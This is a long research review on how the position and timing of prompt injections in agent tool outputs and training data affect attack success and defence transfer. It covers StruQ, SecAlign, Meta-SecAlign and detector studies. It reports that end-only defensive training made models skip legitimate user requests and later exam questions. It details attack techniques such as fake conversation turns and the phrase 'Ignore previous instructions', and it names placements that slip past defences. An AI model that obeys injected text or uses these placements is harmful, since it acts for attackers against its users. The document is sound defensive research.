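Document structure is another possible cause. An injection at the end can look like a separate message added after the document. One at the start or in the middle looks more like part of the document because legitimate text follows it. Mou and colleagues found higher attack success in free-form tool outputs than in JSON or YAML, which mark where each field begins and ends. They suggest that these boundaries make planted text look less like an instruction. This result fits the structural explanation but doesn't test it directly, because they compared formats rather than positions.

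The amount of harmless text may matter too. Liu and colleagues tested the 8B version of Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, on shortened and full papers. Attack success was 0% with the abstract alone, 2% with two more sections and 78% with the full paper. The last figure is uncertain because another set of results gives 100% for full papers and 78% as the model's average over all four tasks, but the increase is very large either way. Liu and colleagues say it could come from a weaker defensive signal in a long input, from changes in position, or both. Guo and colleagues found no clear link between file length and attack success, though they had only 15 files to compare (Spearman's ρ = −0.34, *p* = 0.22).

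Position could also affect whether a model acts on an injected instruction, separately from whether it recognises the attack. Guo and colleagues examined failed attacks in which the model had read the injection. GPT-4o ignored the injection in 81.3% of these cases, explicitly rejected it in 0.7%, and tried but failed to carry out the attacker's goal in the rest. GPT-5.4 ignored it in 66.8% and rejected it in 33.2%. These figures combine all positions, so they don't show whether models ignore an injection more often when it is at the start of the output.

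A more direct test would keep the injection in place and add harmless text after it. If distance from the next action matters, the injection's success rate should fall gradually as the added text gets longer. If the injection works because it looks like a separate message, one ordinary closing sentence might be enough to weaken it.

### Why a weak position does not show how training transfers

These experiments vary the injection's position during testing, not during training. They can therefore show where a model is weak, but not whether resistance learned in one position carries over to another.

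If a developer trained GPT-4o only on injections at the end of tool outputs, the success rate of those injections might fall from 51.2% to, say, 5%. The rate for injections at the start might also fall, or it might stay at 39.5%, and the developer couldn't tell which from measurements made before training.

Training a model to resist injections at the end of a tool output, the most dangerous position, would also protect the easier positions if the model used the same defence everywhere and the end were simply a harder test of it. But if the defence depends on position, success at the end is little evidence that the model will resist injections at the start.

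Testing a defended model at several positions would not settle the matter either, unless the experimenter knew where its training injections had been. The choice of attack also matters. *TopicAttack* tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct defended with SecAlign, which fine-tunes the model to prefer the user's instruction over an injected one. With injections at the end, the older combined attack succeeded in 1.7% of cases and the made-up conversation in 90.7%, so the model's resistance did not carry over to new wording even at the same position. A test that used only the older attack would find success rates near zero at the end, and similar rates at other positions would not show that the model could resist a strong attack there.

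Moving an injection within one output also leaves the older outputs unchanged. In the rent example, testing the injection at the top, middle and bottom of the email would still cover only cases where the injection is in the newest output and not in older ones.

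## Experiments that move an injection to an earlier or later step

An attacker who can write in several places may be able to choose when the agent reads the injection. In the rent example, the same planted sentence could go in the notice or in the later email. Four studies compare earlier and later injections. Earlier ones succeeded more often in two, and the step made little difference in a third. In the fourth, one model was more vulnerable to early injections and another to late ones.

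### The depth study

Rashidi built 20 scenarios, each with a planned sequence of three tools, such as searching for a file, reading it and writing a note. The attacker's goals included forwarding calendar data to an outside address, redirecting emails and deleting files. In each attacked run, the software added an urgent-sounding instruction to only one tool's output. It altered the first tool's output in one set of 20 runs, the second tool's in the next, and so on up to the fifth. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in a call to a tool that can act on the world.

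GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, followed the injection in 60% of runs when it was in the first tool output and in none when it was in the fourth or fifth. But many agents finished before they reached the injection.

| Tool output with the injection | Success in all runs | Runs that never reached it | Success in runs that reached it | 95% interval for those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
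| First | 12 of 20 (60%) | 2 | 12 of 18 (67%) | 44–84% |
| Second | 4 of 20 (20%) | 13 | 4 of 7 (57%) | 25–84% |
| Third | 2 of 20 (10%) | 13 | 2 of 7 (29%) | 8–64% |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 (0%) | 16 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0–49% |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 (0%) | 19 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 0–79% |

In one calendar scenario, for example, the user asks which meetings they have this week, and the planned sequence is to look up the calendar, then a contact, then a note. When the injection was in the calendar, the agent read it and emailed the attacker. When the injection was in the contact record, the agent answered from the calendar alone and never opened the record. The second run counts as a failed attack, although it didn't test whether the model would have resisted.

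The overall success rate is the share of runs that reached the injection multiplied by the success rate among those runs. Between the first and second tools, the share that reached it fell from 90% to 35%, while the success rate among those runs fell only from 67% to 57%. So the overall rate dropped from 60% to 20% mostly because fewer runs reached the injection. It then dropped from 20% to 10% because two fewer attacks worked, though seven runs reached the injection at each of those two steps.

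The zeros for the fourth and fifth tools are very weak evidence because no scenario needed more than three tools. An agent could reach those injections only by making extra calls, which happened in five runs.

### What such small samples can support

Among the runs that reached the injection, the success rate falls at every step. Rashidi takes this as a sign that later injections are also easier to resist, but there are too few runs to establish that. If the step had no effect, a difference as large as the one between the first tool (12 of 18) and the third (2 of 7) would arise by chance about 18% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The second and third tools combined give 6 of 14, or 43%, and a difference that large from the first tool would arise by chance about 28% of the time. If the true rates were 67% and 43%, an experiment would need about 65 runs that reach the injection at each step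 to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The scenarios behind these rates also change from step to step. The four successes at the second tool came from three file scenarios and one email scenario, all of which needed that tool's output to complete the user's task. In the four file scenarios, attacks succeeded twice at the first tool, three times at the second and once at the third. Four runs per step are too few to establish a trend, but the overall decline doesn't appear in every kind of task.

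The exposure counts are also approximate. Rashidi infers exposure from the number of tools the agent called, which assumes that the agent called them in order. In one of the two successes at the third tool, the agent had called that tool early, so it read the injection sooner than the label indicates. A bug also kept the injection out of five combinations of scenario and step, but those runs are still counted in the denominators of 20.

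Rashidi suggests that developers could save computation by checking only the first tool output for hostile text, because 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. The experiment placed injections equally often at each step, but an attacker who knew about the check would move the injection to the second output, where attacks succeeded in three of the four file scenarios.

In 15 of the 20 scenarios, the attack succeeded at one or more steps. From this, Rashidi estimates that an attacker who planted the instruction in every tool output would succeed 75% of the time. This is the closest the study comes to testing injections throughout the context, but the estimate combines separate runs with one injection each. Several copies in the same context might make the agent more suspicious or more willing to comply.

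### Claude Haiku 4.5

When Rashidi repeated the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, no attack succeeded at any step. With the injection in the first tool output, Haiku never read it in 9 of the 20 runs because it called no tools. In the other 11, it called at least one tool but did not do what the attacker wanted.

Zero successes in 11 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, still well below GPT-4o-mini's 67%. The later steps add almost no evidence, because Haiku called two or more tools in only 18 of its 120 runs, and those 120 include 20 runs without an injection.

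Rashidi expects injections' success rate against Haiku to rise towards the 60% seen with GPT-4o-mini in a deployment that required Haiku to use tools every time. The 11 runs in which Haiku did use tools suggest otherwise, although they may have been the easier cases. For example, Haiku called no tools in any of the four data-deletion scenarios, so its resistance there is untested.

### Three other comparisons

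Mou and colleagues wanted most agents to reach the injection, so they first ran each task without an attack to find the text fields that the agent read. They then put the injection in the field the agent had read first, the one it had read second, or a random one from that set. Every injection was a message that claimed to come from the user and included a ready-made tool call. Earlier injections consistently succeeded more often.

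This is better evidence of an early advantage than the depth study, because tasks in this benchmark average more than 15 steps, so later injections still fall well within the task. But the earliest and second-earliest fields belong to different tools, so the test changes the kind of text along with the step. The system that chooses where to attack also favors fields the agent reads early, so the benchmark's overall success rates probably describe early injections better than late ones.

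Guo and colleagues separated the effect of the step from the effect of the kind of text. They took one workflow task in which the agent reads GitHub, Slack, Confluence and Jira, and wrote 24 versions of the user's request, one for each possible reading order. Each source therefore appeared six times in each place in the order. They combined the 24 orders with four locations for the injection, five attacker goals and three positions within the text, for a total of 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4. The rates below count only runs in which the agent read the injection.

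| When the agent read the injected source | Attack success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.8% | 4.4–10.4% |
| Second | 3.5% | 1.9–6.2% |
| Third | 5.4% | 3.4–8.7% |
| Fourth | 4.9% | 3.0–7.9% |

The rates show no steady trend, and all four intervals overlap. Guo and colleagues conclude that success depends more on which source carries the injection than on when the agent reads it. In the same runs, the rates by source ranged from 1.4% for Jira to 6.9% for Slack.

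The test has the best design of the four, but it covers only one task and a model that seldom followed the injection. Each rate is based on at most 24 successes in at most 360 runs per position. The intervals are consistent with a true rate that falls from 8% at the first source to 4% at the last, or one that rises slightly. Repeating the test with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which followed 65.3% of injections in the workflow testbed, would give a much clearer answer.

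The fourth comparison uses agents that control a computer by looking at screenshots. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) placed malicious messages in copies of an email client and a messaging app. An early injection was visible in the agent's first screenshot, for example as the first email in the inbox. A late one appeared only in a later screenshot, for example as the last email. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was more vulnerable to late injections and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to early ones, but both models followed many of both kinds.

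The two applications account for only 69 of the benchmark's 306 test cases, and the Claude agents ran on only some of those, so either difference could be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced both Claude models. The result for Sonnet 3.5 is still informative because exposure can't easily explain it. Cao and colleagues calculate success rates over all test cases, including any in which the agent never scrolled down to the last email. Such cases would lower the measured success rate of late injections, yet late injections succeeded more often.

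### Why the results differ

The largest apparent conflict between the two studies arises because some runs never reach the injection. Rashidi's overall success rate falls by a factor of 6 from the first tool to the third, from 60% to 10%. In the read-order test, even the extremes of the intervals allow a fall by a factor of only about 3.5 between the first source and the last. Among runs that reached the injection, however, Rashidi's rate falls by a factor of 2.3, from 67% to 29%, which is within the range the read-order test allows. Both studies are therefore compatible with a moderate decline or with no decline.

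Mou and colleagues accounted for exposure and still found an advantage for early injections. One possible reason is that they score only the final state of the environment, and an early injection has more steps left to change it. In a 15-step run, an injection read at step 2 can influence 13 later actions, while one read at step 12 can influence only three. The early injection could therefore score higher even if the model were equally likely to follow either one at any single decision.

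*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 paper on agents with incomplete instructions, varied the timing of legitimate messages. It supplied the missing information at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected length of a run. On one benchmark, clarifying the goal at the 10% point gave a score of 0.78, compared with 0.40 without any clarification, and most of the benefit came early in the run. Clarifying a constraint helped very little at any point. These messages came from the user and some groups had as few as five cases, so the numbers don't transfer to injections, but the method would. Setting the injection point as a share of each task's usual length would avoid Rashidi's problem of placing injections after most agents have finished.

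The number of steps left after an injection can't be the whole explanation, because longer tasks leave more steps but seem to be safer. Guo and colleagues grouped coding tasks by how many smaller tasks they contained. The attack success rate was 23.8% for single tasks, 12.2% for combinations of two or three, and 10.7% for combinations of four or five. Longer tasks also give the agent more user instructions and more legitimate work, either of which may compete with the injection. A study that compares early injections in short tasks with late injections in long ones couldn't separate these effects from the effect of the step where the injection appears.

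Rashidi hypothesizes that harmless tool outputs build up a picture of the task, so that a later injection looks more out of place. He notes, however, that the scenarios in which agents keep going may be ones where the model is more committed to the user's goal. Evidence from related problems is mixed. *ContextLeak* (2026), which studies malicious tools built to steal an agent's context, found that the attack worked about equally well regardless of the number of earlier conversation rounds. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) found that a defensive system prompt became less effective against jailbreaks as harmless padding made the context longer, and that with enough padding the model did worse with the prompt than without it. Neither experiment used an injection in a tool output, but both give reason to doubt that a long harmless history protects an agent.

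A longer history can also help the attacker. The studies by Rashidi and by Guo and colleagues use injections that don't refer to what the agent has already done. In *ContextLure* (2026), the attacker can see the harmless conversation history and write the injection to fit it. Attack success on AgentDojo was 33.8%, compared with 20.3% for the benchmark's own attack. An attacker who can see the history has more of it to use at later steps, so tests with fixed wording may underestimate the risk from late injections by such an attacker.

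The agent's task when it reads the injection may matter more than the step number. On the email platform in *VPI-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails, but in only 16.67% when the user had asked for a summary. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two tasks, since an agent already writing and sending messages has less reason to find another such request odd. An agent's work also changes during a run, so a planted account number might work best late, when the agent is about to move money, while a request to open another file might work better early.

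The four studies also tested different target models, though some may share a name, and even two successive versions of Claude Sonnet gave opposite results.

### Later injections are not older injections

In most of these designs, the injection is the newest text in the context when the agent first reads it. Moving it to a later step puts more text before it but doesn't make it older. If the agent obeys in its next action, the injection's age at that decision is 0, no matter which step the injection appears in.

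In the successful attacks that Rashidi describes in detail, the agent carries out the attacker's instruction in its next tool call. His results are therefore mainly about recent-only injections that arrive after histories of different lengths. They do not measure how often GPT-4o-mini would ignore an instruction in the first tool output and then follow it two steps later.

Some of the other successes probably involved older text. One attacker goal in the read-order test was to add a phishing notice to the agent's summary. If the agent wrote the summary after reading all four sources, an injection in the first source would have been three outputs old, and one in the last source would have been new. The small differences between the rates might then suggest that age matters little for GPT-5.4. But Guo and colleagues combine all five goals and don't break down the successes by the step at which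 the agent acted, so the results can't separate the two effects.

Training a model on injections in the newest output at steps 1 to 15 would cover the range of histories in these experiments, but none of the training examples would include tool outputs after the injection.

Rashidi suggests padding the context with neutral tool outputs to find out why later injections fail. Padding placed before the injection would show whether a longer history protects the model. Experimenters could also add the padding after the injection, keeping the attacker's target action fixed, to test whether the model still resists as the injection gets older.

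## Fine-tuning experiments that vary where training injections sit

The experiments so far moved injections only at test time. Testing whether resistance transfers requires changing where injections sit in the training data. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen and colleagues) compared two versions of a Llama model, one trained with injections only at the end of the untrusted text and the other with injections at the start and the end. The end-only version lost most of its ability to carry out users' tasks, but in most tests it was no easier to attack than the other version.

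### How StruQ and SecAlign make training examples

Meta-SecAlign builds on two earlier methods with the same lead author, Sizhe Chen. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) divided the model's input into an instruction from a trusted developer and data that may come from anyone. Reserved tokens mark the boundary, and ordinary software deletes those tokens from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. *StruQ* then fine-tuned a model to follow instructions only in the instruction part.

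The researchers made the training examples from a public collection of instructions and answers. They left half of the examples unchanged. In a quarter, they added the instruction from another random example to the end of the data. In the last quarter, they also put a fake answer and fake headings before the added instruction, so that the first task seemed finished and a new one seemed to begin. The training target was always the answer to the original instruction.

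On two 7-billion-parameter models, StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack to 2% or less across 208 test cases. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for an effective string of tokens, still succeeded in 58% of cases on the Llama model and 56% on the Mistral model.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attributed this weakness to the training target. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but a language model can produce so many different answers that this barely lowers the probability of the attacker's answer. SecAlign therefore gives the model both answers:

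1. Take an example with an instruction and some data. The instruction might ask for a Python function, and the data might be "Determine whether a number is prime."
2. Take the instruction from another random example, such as "Do dinosaurs exist?", and add it to the end of the data. In 10% of cases, put a fake answer and fake headings before it.
3. Use the answer to the original instruction, the Python function, as the preferred answer *y*<sub>w</sub>.
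4. Use the answer to the added instruction, "No, dinosaurs are extinct", as the rejected answer *y*<sub>l</sub>.
5. Fine-tune the model to favour *y*<sub>w</sub> over *y*<sub>l</sub>.

Both answers are already in the collection, so nobody has to write attacks or label responses. The last step minimises the loss from direct preference optimisation, a standard method for training a model on pairs of answers:

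*L* = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*)] )

Here *x* is the input with the injection, π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, which was 0.1, controls how far the model can move from its starting point. The two models are identical when training begins, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the preferred answer keeps its probability and the rejected answer becomes *e*<sup>20</sup> times less likely, the loss falls to −log σ(2), or about 0.13.

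SecAlign held up much better than StruQ against attacks that search for effective injection text. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the strongest of these attacks succeeded in 8% of cases against SecAlign and 45% against StruQ. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rates were 1% and 27%.

SecAlign isn't adversarial training in the strict sense, because the researchers fixed all the training attacks in advance. GCG takes more than 30 minutes per example, which made it too slow to run during training. (Later methods such as SecPO do train against stronger attacks.)

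The loss doesn't refer to roles or positions, and SecAlign put every injection at the end of the data, which was also the end of the input. A model could therefore have reached a low loss in at least two ways, by rejecting instructions in the data or by rejecting whichever instruction came last. SecAlign also left out examples without data, so the trusted instruction never came last in its training. StruQ kept those examples, which may have made rejecting the last instruction less useful to its models.

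Both papers also put their test injections at the end, because that position favours the attacker most. Their attack success rates therefore can't distinguish the two rules.

### What end-only training did to a larger model

For Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 19,157 pairs of answers. They added a separate message role to mark untrusted data. In one version, every injection was at the end of the data. In the other, 45% of the examples had a plain injection at the end, 45% had one at the start, and 10% had a fake conversation turn at the end.

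For example, the user might ask for a recipe for a dish named in the data. The data would be "Omelette. What are the origins of yoga?" with the injection at the end, and "What are the origins of yoga? Omelette." with it at the start.

Every row of the table except the second shows utility without attacks. WASP tests agents that navigate the web. The next four rows are tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the last two compare the model's answers with another model's.

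| Utility test | Cases | Undefended | End only | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 97 | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo under attack | 949 | 43.4% | 14.9% | 79.5% |
| WASP | 37 | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| MMLU | 14,079 | 86.3% | 82.1% | 85.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 67.7% | 59.9% | 67.6% |
| BBH | 6,511 | 85.2% | 80.0% | 84.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 50.0% | 38.9% | 48.0% |
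| AlpacaEval2 | 805 | 44.2% | 43.2% | 44.7% |
| SEP | 9,160 | 62.1% | 63.8% | 60.4% |

The end-only model completed 15 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks, and the other model completed 82. The rent example is one of the tasks where they differed. The system prompt gives several instructions about using tools, and the user's request comes after them. The agent has not yet read any tool output, so an attacker has had no chance to interfere. The end-only model returned an empty message. The other model wrote that it needed to read the file first, and it called the right tool.

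Chen and colleagues conclude that the end-only model had learned the shortcut of ignoring any instruction that came last in the final message. In the rent example, that was the user's request.

The AlpacaEval2 result suggests a somewhat narrower rule. In 597 of its 805 cases, the input is a single instruction with no data. A model that always ignored the last instruction would have failed nearly all of them, but the end-only model scored almost as well as the undefended one. The rent task differs because other instructions come before the user's request. In training, the preferred answer always answered the earlier of two instructions, so the model may have learned to follow the earlier one and ignore the later one. This would also fit the losses on MMLU-Pro and BBH, where several worked examples come before the question. The experiments don't establish which rule the model learned.

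The test setup may have worsened the AgentDojo result. Chen and colleagues used the sandwich defence in these runs, which repeated the user's request in the same place as the training injections. They also tested the undefended and start-and-end models without the repeated request, but not the end-only model.

### Why utility rose above the undefended model's

One defence raised AgentDojo utility from 59.8% to 84.5%, which is surprising because its training examples contained no tool calls. Chen and colleagues found in the logs that the undefended model often either produced no tool call that the software could execute or kept repeating and restarting its calls. Both problems disappeared after fine-tuning. They could not explain why, because Meta has not published enough detail about how it trained the original model.

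The gain seems specific to the Llama-3.3 model. With the same defence, AgentDojo utility fell slightly on the other three models, from 43.3% to 42.3% on Qwen3-4B, from 89.7% to 87.6% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 56.7% to 54.6% on Llama-4-Scout. The gain on the Llama-3.3 model was smaller without the sandwich defence, from 62.9% to 79.4%.

The 69-point gap between the two trained versions overstates the harm from the shortcut, because some of the gap comes from fixing tool-calling problems that the model had before any defensive training. End-only training lowered the score by 44 points compared with the undefended model.

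The source of the training answers mattered as well as the position of the injections. The original SecAlign took its answers from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, while Meta-SecAlign uses the undefended model's own answers. Chen and colleagues tested all four combinations of injection position and answer source.

| Source of training answers | Injection position | AgentDojo utility | SEP attack success |
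|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | End only (original SecAlign) | 6.2% | 12.4% |
| text-davinci-003 | Start and end | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| The model itself | End only | 15.5% | 4.0% |
| The model itself | Start and end | 84.5% | 4.0% |

Changing the position of the training injections added 9 points of utility when the model was trained on the old answers and 69 points when it was trained on its own. Either the old position or the old answers alone made the agent perform badly, so a developer who changed only the position would have seen a small benefit and might have dismissed it.

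Training on better answers from GPT-5 didn't solve the problem either. With start-and-end injections, AgentDojo utility was 57.7%, but attack success rose to 7.7% on AgentDojo and 36.2% on SEP. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difference in style between GPT-5 and the model being trained.

### Moving the defence instead of the injection

*Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the injections at the end, but left the model's parameters unchanged and added a few artificial tokens to its input. Each token is a list of about 4,000 numbers that matches no word. The researchers adjusted these numbers using StruQ's training examples and loss until the model ignored injections. Developers can include the tokens when security matters and leave them out otherwise.

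They tested putting the tokens before or after the rest of the input to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Utility here is the share of answers a judge model preferred to GPT-4's, and attack success is measured over 208 cases.

| Number of tokens | Utility, tokens at start | Utility, tokens at end | Attack success, start | Attack success, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4% | 10.7% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 28.5% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
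| 20 | 29.0% | 14.6% | 0% | 0% |

Without the tokens, utility was 29.1% and attack success was 69.2%. Placing the tokens at either position stopped almost all of these attacks, and the start was better only for utility.

Chen and colleagues suggest that tokens at the start have more control over the output because they can attend to everything after them, but in causal attention, later tokens attend to earlier ones. Tokens at the start can therefore change how the model encodes the request and the data, while tokens at the end act only after that encoding. By then it may be too late to separate the injection from the legitimate task without damaging both, although the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

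In an agent, tokens at the start would come before every tool output, which might help the model resist injections anywhere in its context. But the paper's agent test was InjecAgent, where a single tool output contains the injection. There, the tokens cut average attack success across four models to about a fifth. GCG attacks run with full knowledge of the tokens still succeeded 48.8% of the time on average.

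### Whether end-only training leaves the start exposed

The utility results show that end-only training can teach a harmful rule, but they don't show that the model is easier to attack at other positions. The relevant evidence for that is the attack results for the two Meta-SecAlign versions.

| Attack test | Cases | Undefended | End only | Start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 208 | 95.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
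| SEP | 9,160 | 99.7% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker | 31,134 | 19.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | 949 | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| WASP, agent diverted at any point | 84 | 20.2% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| WASP, attacker's task completed | 84 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

Chen and colleagues don't break these rates down by position, but their scoring method limits how high the rate for start injections could be. On AlpacaFarm and SEP, they tried six versions of each attack, two with the injection before the data, and counted a success if any version worked. The end-only model resisted all six versions in all 208 AlpacaFarm cases, including those with the injection at the start (with a 95% upper limit of 1.8% on the true rate). On SEP, start injections succeeded in at most 4.0% of cases. TaskTracker sets a separate position for each injection, and the end-only model followed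 0.2% of those injections.

Training on injections at the end of the data protected the start of the data, at least against fixed wordings in a single block of text. We would expect this if the model had learned to follow the earlier instruction, because an injection at the start of the data still comes after the user's request.

The original SecAlign may be an exception, where resistance to end injections didn't transfer to start injections. With the older training answers, attacks on SEP succeeded 12.4% of the time against the model trained only on end injections, compared with 3.4% against the model trained on both start and end injections. Start injections could account for the difference, but the six attack versions also include fake conversations, and the published rate isn't broken down by version.

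The WASP results hint at the same pattern, but less strongly. Attacks diverted the end-only agent in 5 of 84 cases and the other agent in 1 of 84. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 21% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

The end-only model looks slightly safer on AgentDojo, where no attacks succeeded against it, compared with 18 against the start-and-end model. This may overstate its safety, because an agent that returns an empty message never reads the injection. Suppose the end-only model read injections only in the 14.9% of attacked runs where it completed the user's task, which is about 141 runs. Even if the true attack success rate were 1.9%, there would be about a 7% chance that no attacks succeeded. The model probably read injections in some failed runs too, so the real comparison lies between this estimate and the published one.

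Training with injections at both ends of the data also seems to protect the middle. Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 insert 2 to 10 rewordings of the same injection into the middle of each of 11,000 news articles. The attack succeeded on 52.9% of articles with the undefended model and on none with the start-and-end model. They didn't test the end-only model this way, so the result doesn't show which training positions were necessary.

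Moving nearly half of the training injections to the start didn't noticeably weaken the defence at the end either. On the 70B model, GCG, which adds its optimised text after an end injection, succeeded in 47.1% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 53.8% against the original SecAlign. That difference is within sampling error, and the two models were trained on different answers.

### A defended model tested at three positions

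*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group led by Yulin Chen, reports attack success by position for models with StruQ training. The group trained three chat models on plain injections, without fake conversations, and tested each on 900 question-answering passages. Each cell below gives the attack success rate before and after training.

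| Attack and model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions", Llama-3-8B | 38.8% → 3.4% | 15.7% → 0.2% | 69.2% → 2.6% |
| "Ignore previous instructions", Qwen2-7B | 42.1% → 0.6% | 23.9% → 0.2% | 63.3% → 1.2% |
| "Ignore previous instructions", Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1% → 2.3% | 37.1% → 0.2% | 76.1% → 4.8% |
| Fake conversation, Llama-3-8B | 33.3% → 0.8% | 35.2% → 17.7% | 75.8% → 75.3% |
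| Fake conversation, Qwen2-7B | 63.4% → 9.1% | 78.0% → 49.4% | 96.4% → 94.6% |
| Fake conversation, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.2% → 0.2% | 73.6% → 31.8% | 85.4% → 86.2% |

StruQ's published recipe puts training injections at the end. If this group did the same, the first three rows show good transfer to injections at the start and in the middle. Accuracy on the original questions fell by two to four points, so the models didn't become secure by no longer answering.

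In one small exception, training Llama-3-8B barely reduced the success rate of a bare injection at the start, from 4.1% to 3.3%, though the attack rarely worked there anyway. At the end, training reduced its success rate from 46.9% to 0.7%.

The results for fake conversations were very different. Training stopped nearly all of those placed at the start, about half or less of those in the middle on two models, and almost none of those at the end. If the training injections were at the end, the models were least resistant to this new attack in the position they had trained on. A model that simply rejected the last instruction would have done well there.

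Document structure is a likely reason, because a fake turn looks most convincing when none of the passage follows it. This may also help injections at the end of a passage succeed against undefended models. The original StruQ included fake conversations in training and reduced the success rate of even the most convincing ones to 2% or less, so the kind of attack in the training data mattered more here than its position.

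### Detectors trained at one position

The same paper contains the most direct test of transfer between positions, although the trained models were detectors, which label a document clean or injected, rather than agents. Chen and colleagues trained separate detectors on passages with injections only at the start, only in the middle or only at the end, then measured how often each detector caught injections at each of the three positions.

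Each detector did well at the position it was trained on and much worse elsewhere. Detectors trained on injections in the middle transferred best, while those trained on injections at the start or the end missed more injections elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should still include all three positions in training.

These drops may look larger than they would for a typical attack. For each pair of positions, the researchers report the lowest detection rate across several kinds of attack, so one kind that the detector misses is enough to give a poor result.

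The detectors could catch injections at every position when their training data included injections at every position. In the full recipe, 40% of the passages were clean, 15% had an injection at the start, 30% had one in the middle and 15% had one at the end. A small detector with half a billion parameters, trained on this mix, caught at least 93% of every kind of attack at every position. It flagged no clean passages from the same source as its training data, but it wrongly flagged 27.3% of clean passages from another source.

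Training with injections in the middle may transfer better because the injection has ordinary text on both sides. A detector trained with injections at the end can succeed by checking only whether the last sentence is a command, while one trained with injections in the middle has to find a command among other sentences. The paper doesn't test this explanation.

The result may not fully apply to agents. A detector receives only the document, so it has to recognise an injection by its content or position. An agent trained with Meta-SecAlign also receives a role marker on all untrusted text, and a rule based on that marker would work at any position. The better transfer in the Llama and StruQ results could be due to such markers, or to those models having already learned to recognise instructions before their defensive training.

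### The position that none of these experiments varied

All of this work varied the injection's position within a single piece of text. In both Meta-SecAlign versions, the injection was in the last message before the model answered, so its age was 0 and the training was recent-only. Neither version's training included an example in which a clean tool output followed a hostile one.

The AgentDojo tests provide some evidence about older injections, because the benchmark counts a success at any step after the agent reads the injection. The start-and-end model's rate of 1.9% therefore includes decisions where the injection was already old. But the attack used fixed wording and was not designed to wait for a better moment. Chen and colleagues note that only one untrusted turn contained an injection and that they did not test attacks spread over several messages.

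The training data also has a gap in message order, because the instruction to follow came before the injection in every example. This order holds throughout a run with a single user request. But if the user makes a second request after the agent has read a hostile email, the injection comes before the instruction that the agent should now follow. A model that had learned to favour the earlier instruction could then fail, even if it resisted the same email when first reading it.

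The StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign papers and the detector study do not report an agent's results for each combination of training and test position. Researchers could get these results by training one model on injections in the newest tool output, another on injections in older outputs and a third on both, then testing all three with injections of different ages.

These experiments would need only modest computing power, since Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign in under half an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Building the training data would take more work. A SecAlign example has one block of data and one answer, which ordinary instruction datasets can supply, but an example with an old injection needs a realistic agent run with several tool outputs and a correct next action after each.

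## Tests of defended models on harmless text late in the prompt

Experimenters can test for a positional shortcut without attacking the model by putting a harmless request from the user late in the prompt, where the injections appeared during training. A model that judges text by who wrote it should carry out the request, while a model that has learned to reject late text will skip it. In the rent example, the user might ask in one message how much the rent has gone up and when the next payment is due. If the undefended model answers both questions and the defended model answers only the first, the defence has made the model ignore a legitimate question.

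The two requests should differ only in order. If the second also has a different role marker, the model may be reacting to the marker, as its developers intended.

### Two exam questions in one prompt

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, ran this kind of test on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ or SecAlign. The injections used in that training were all at the end of the data. Each test prompt contained two unrelated questions from the same exam and asked the model to answer both. Most of the questions, 1,204 in 57 subjects, came from the multiple-choice test MMLU.

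Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6.0% of the first questions and 90.0% of the second, compared with 0.5% and 4.0% for the undefended Llama 3. The pattern was similar for Mistral.

| Mistral version | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered | First question correct | Second question correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
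| SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

Unanswered questions count as wrong, which explains most of the low accuracy on the second question. The StruQ version answered 37.8% of the second questions and got 19.1% right, so about half of its answers were correct, much like the undefended model's. (It may have answered the easier ones.)

Both defended versions answered nearly all of the first questions, but their accuracy was about 15 points below the undefended model's. Position doesn't explain this loss, so defensive training seems to have done some general damage as well.

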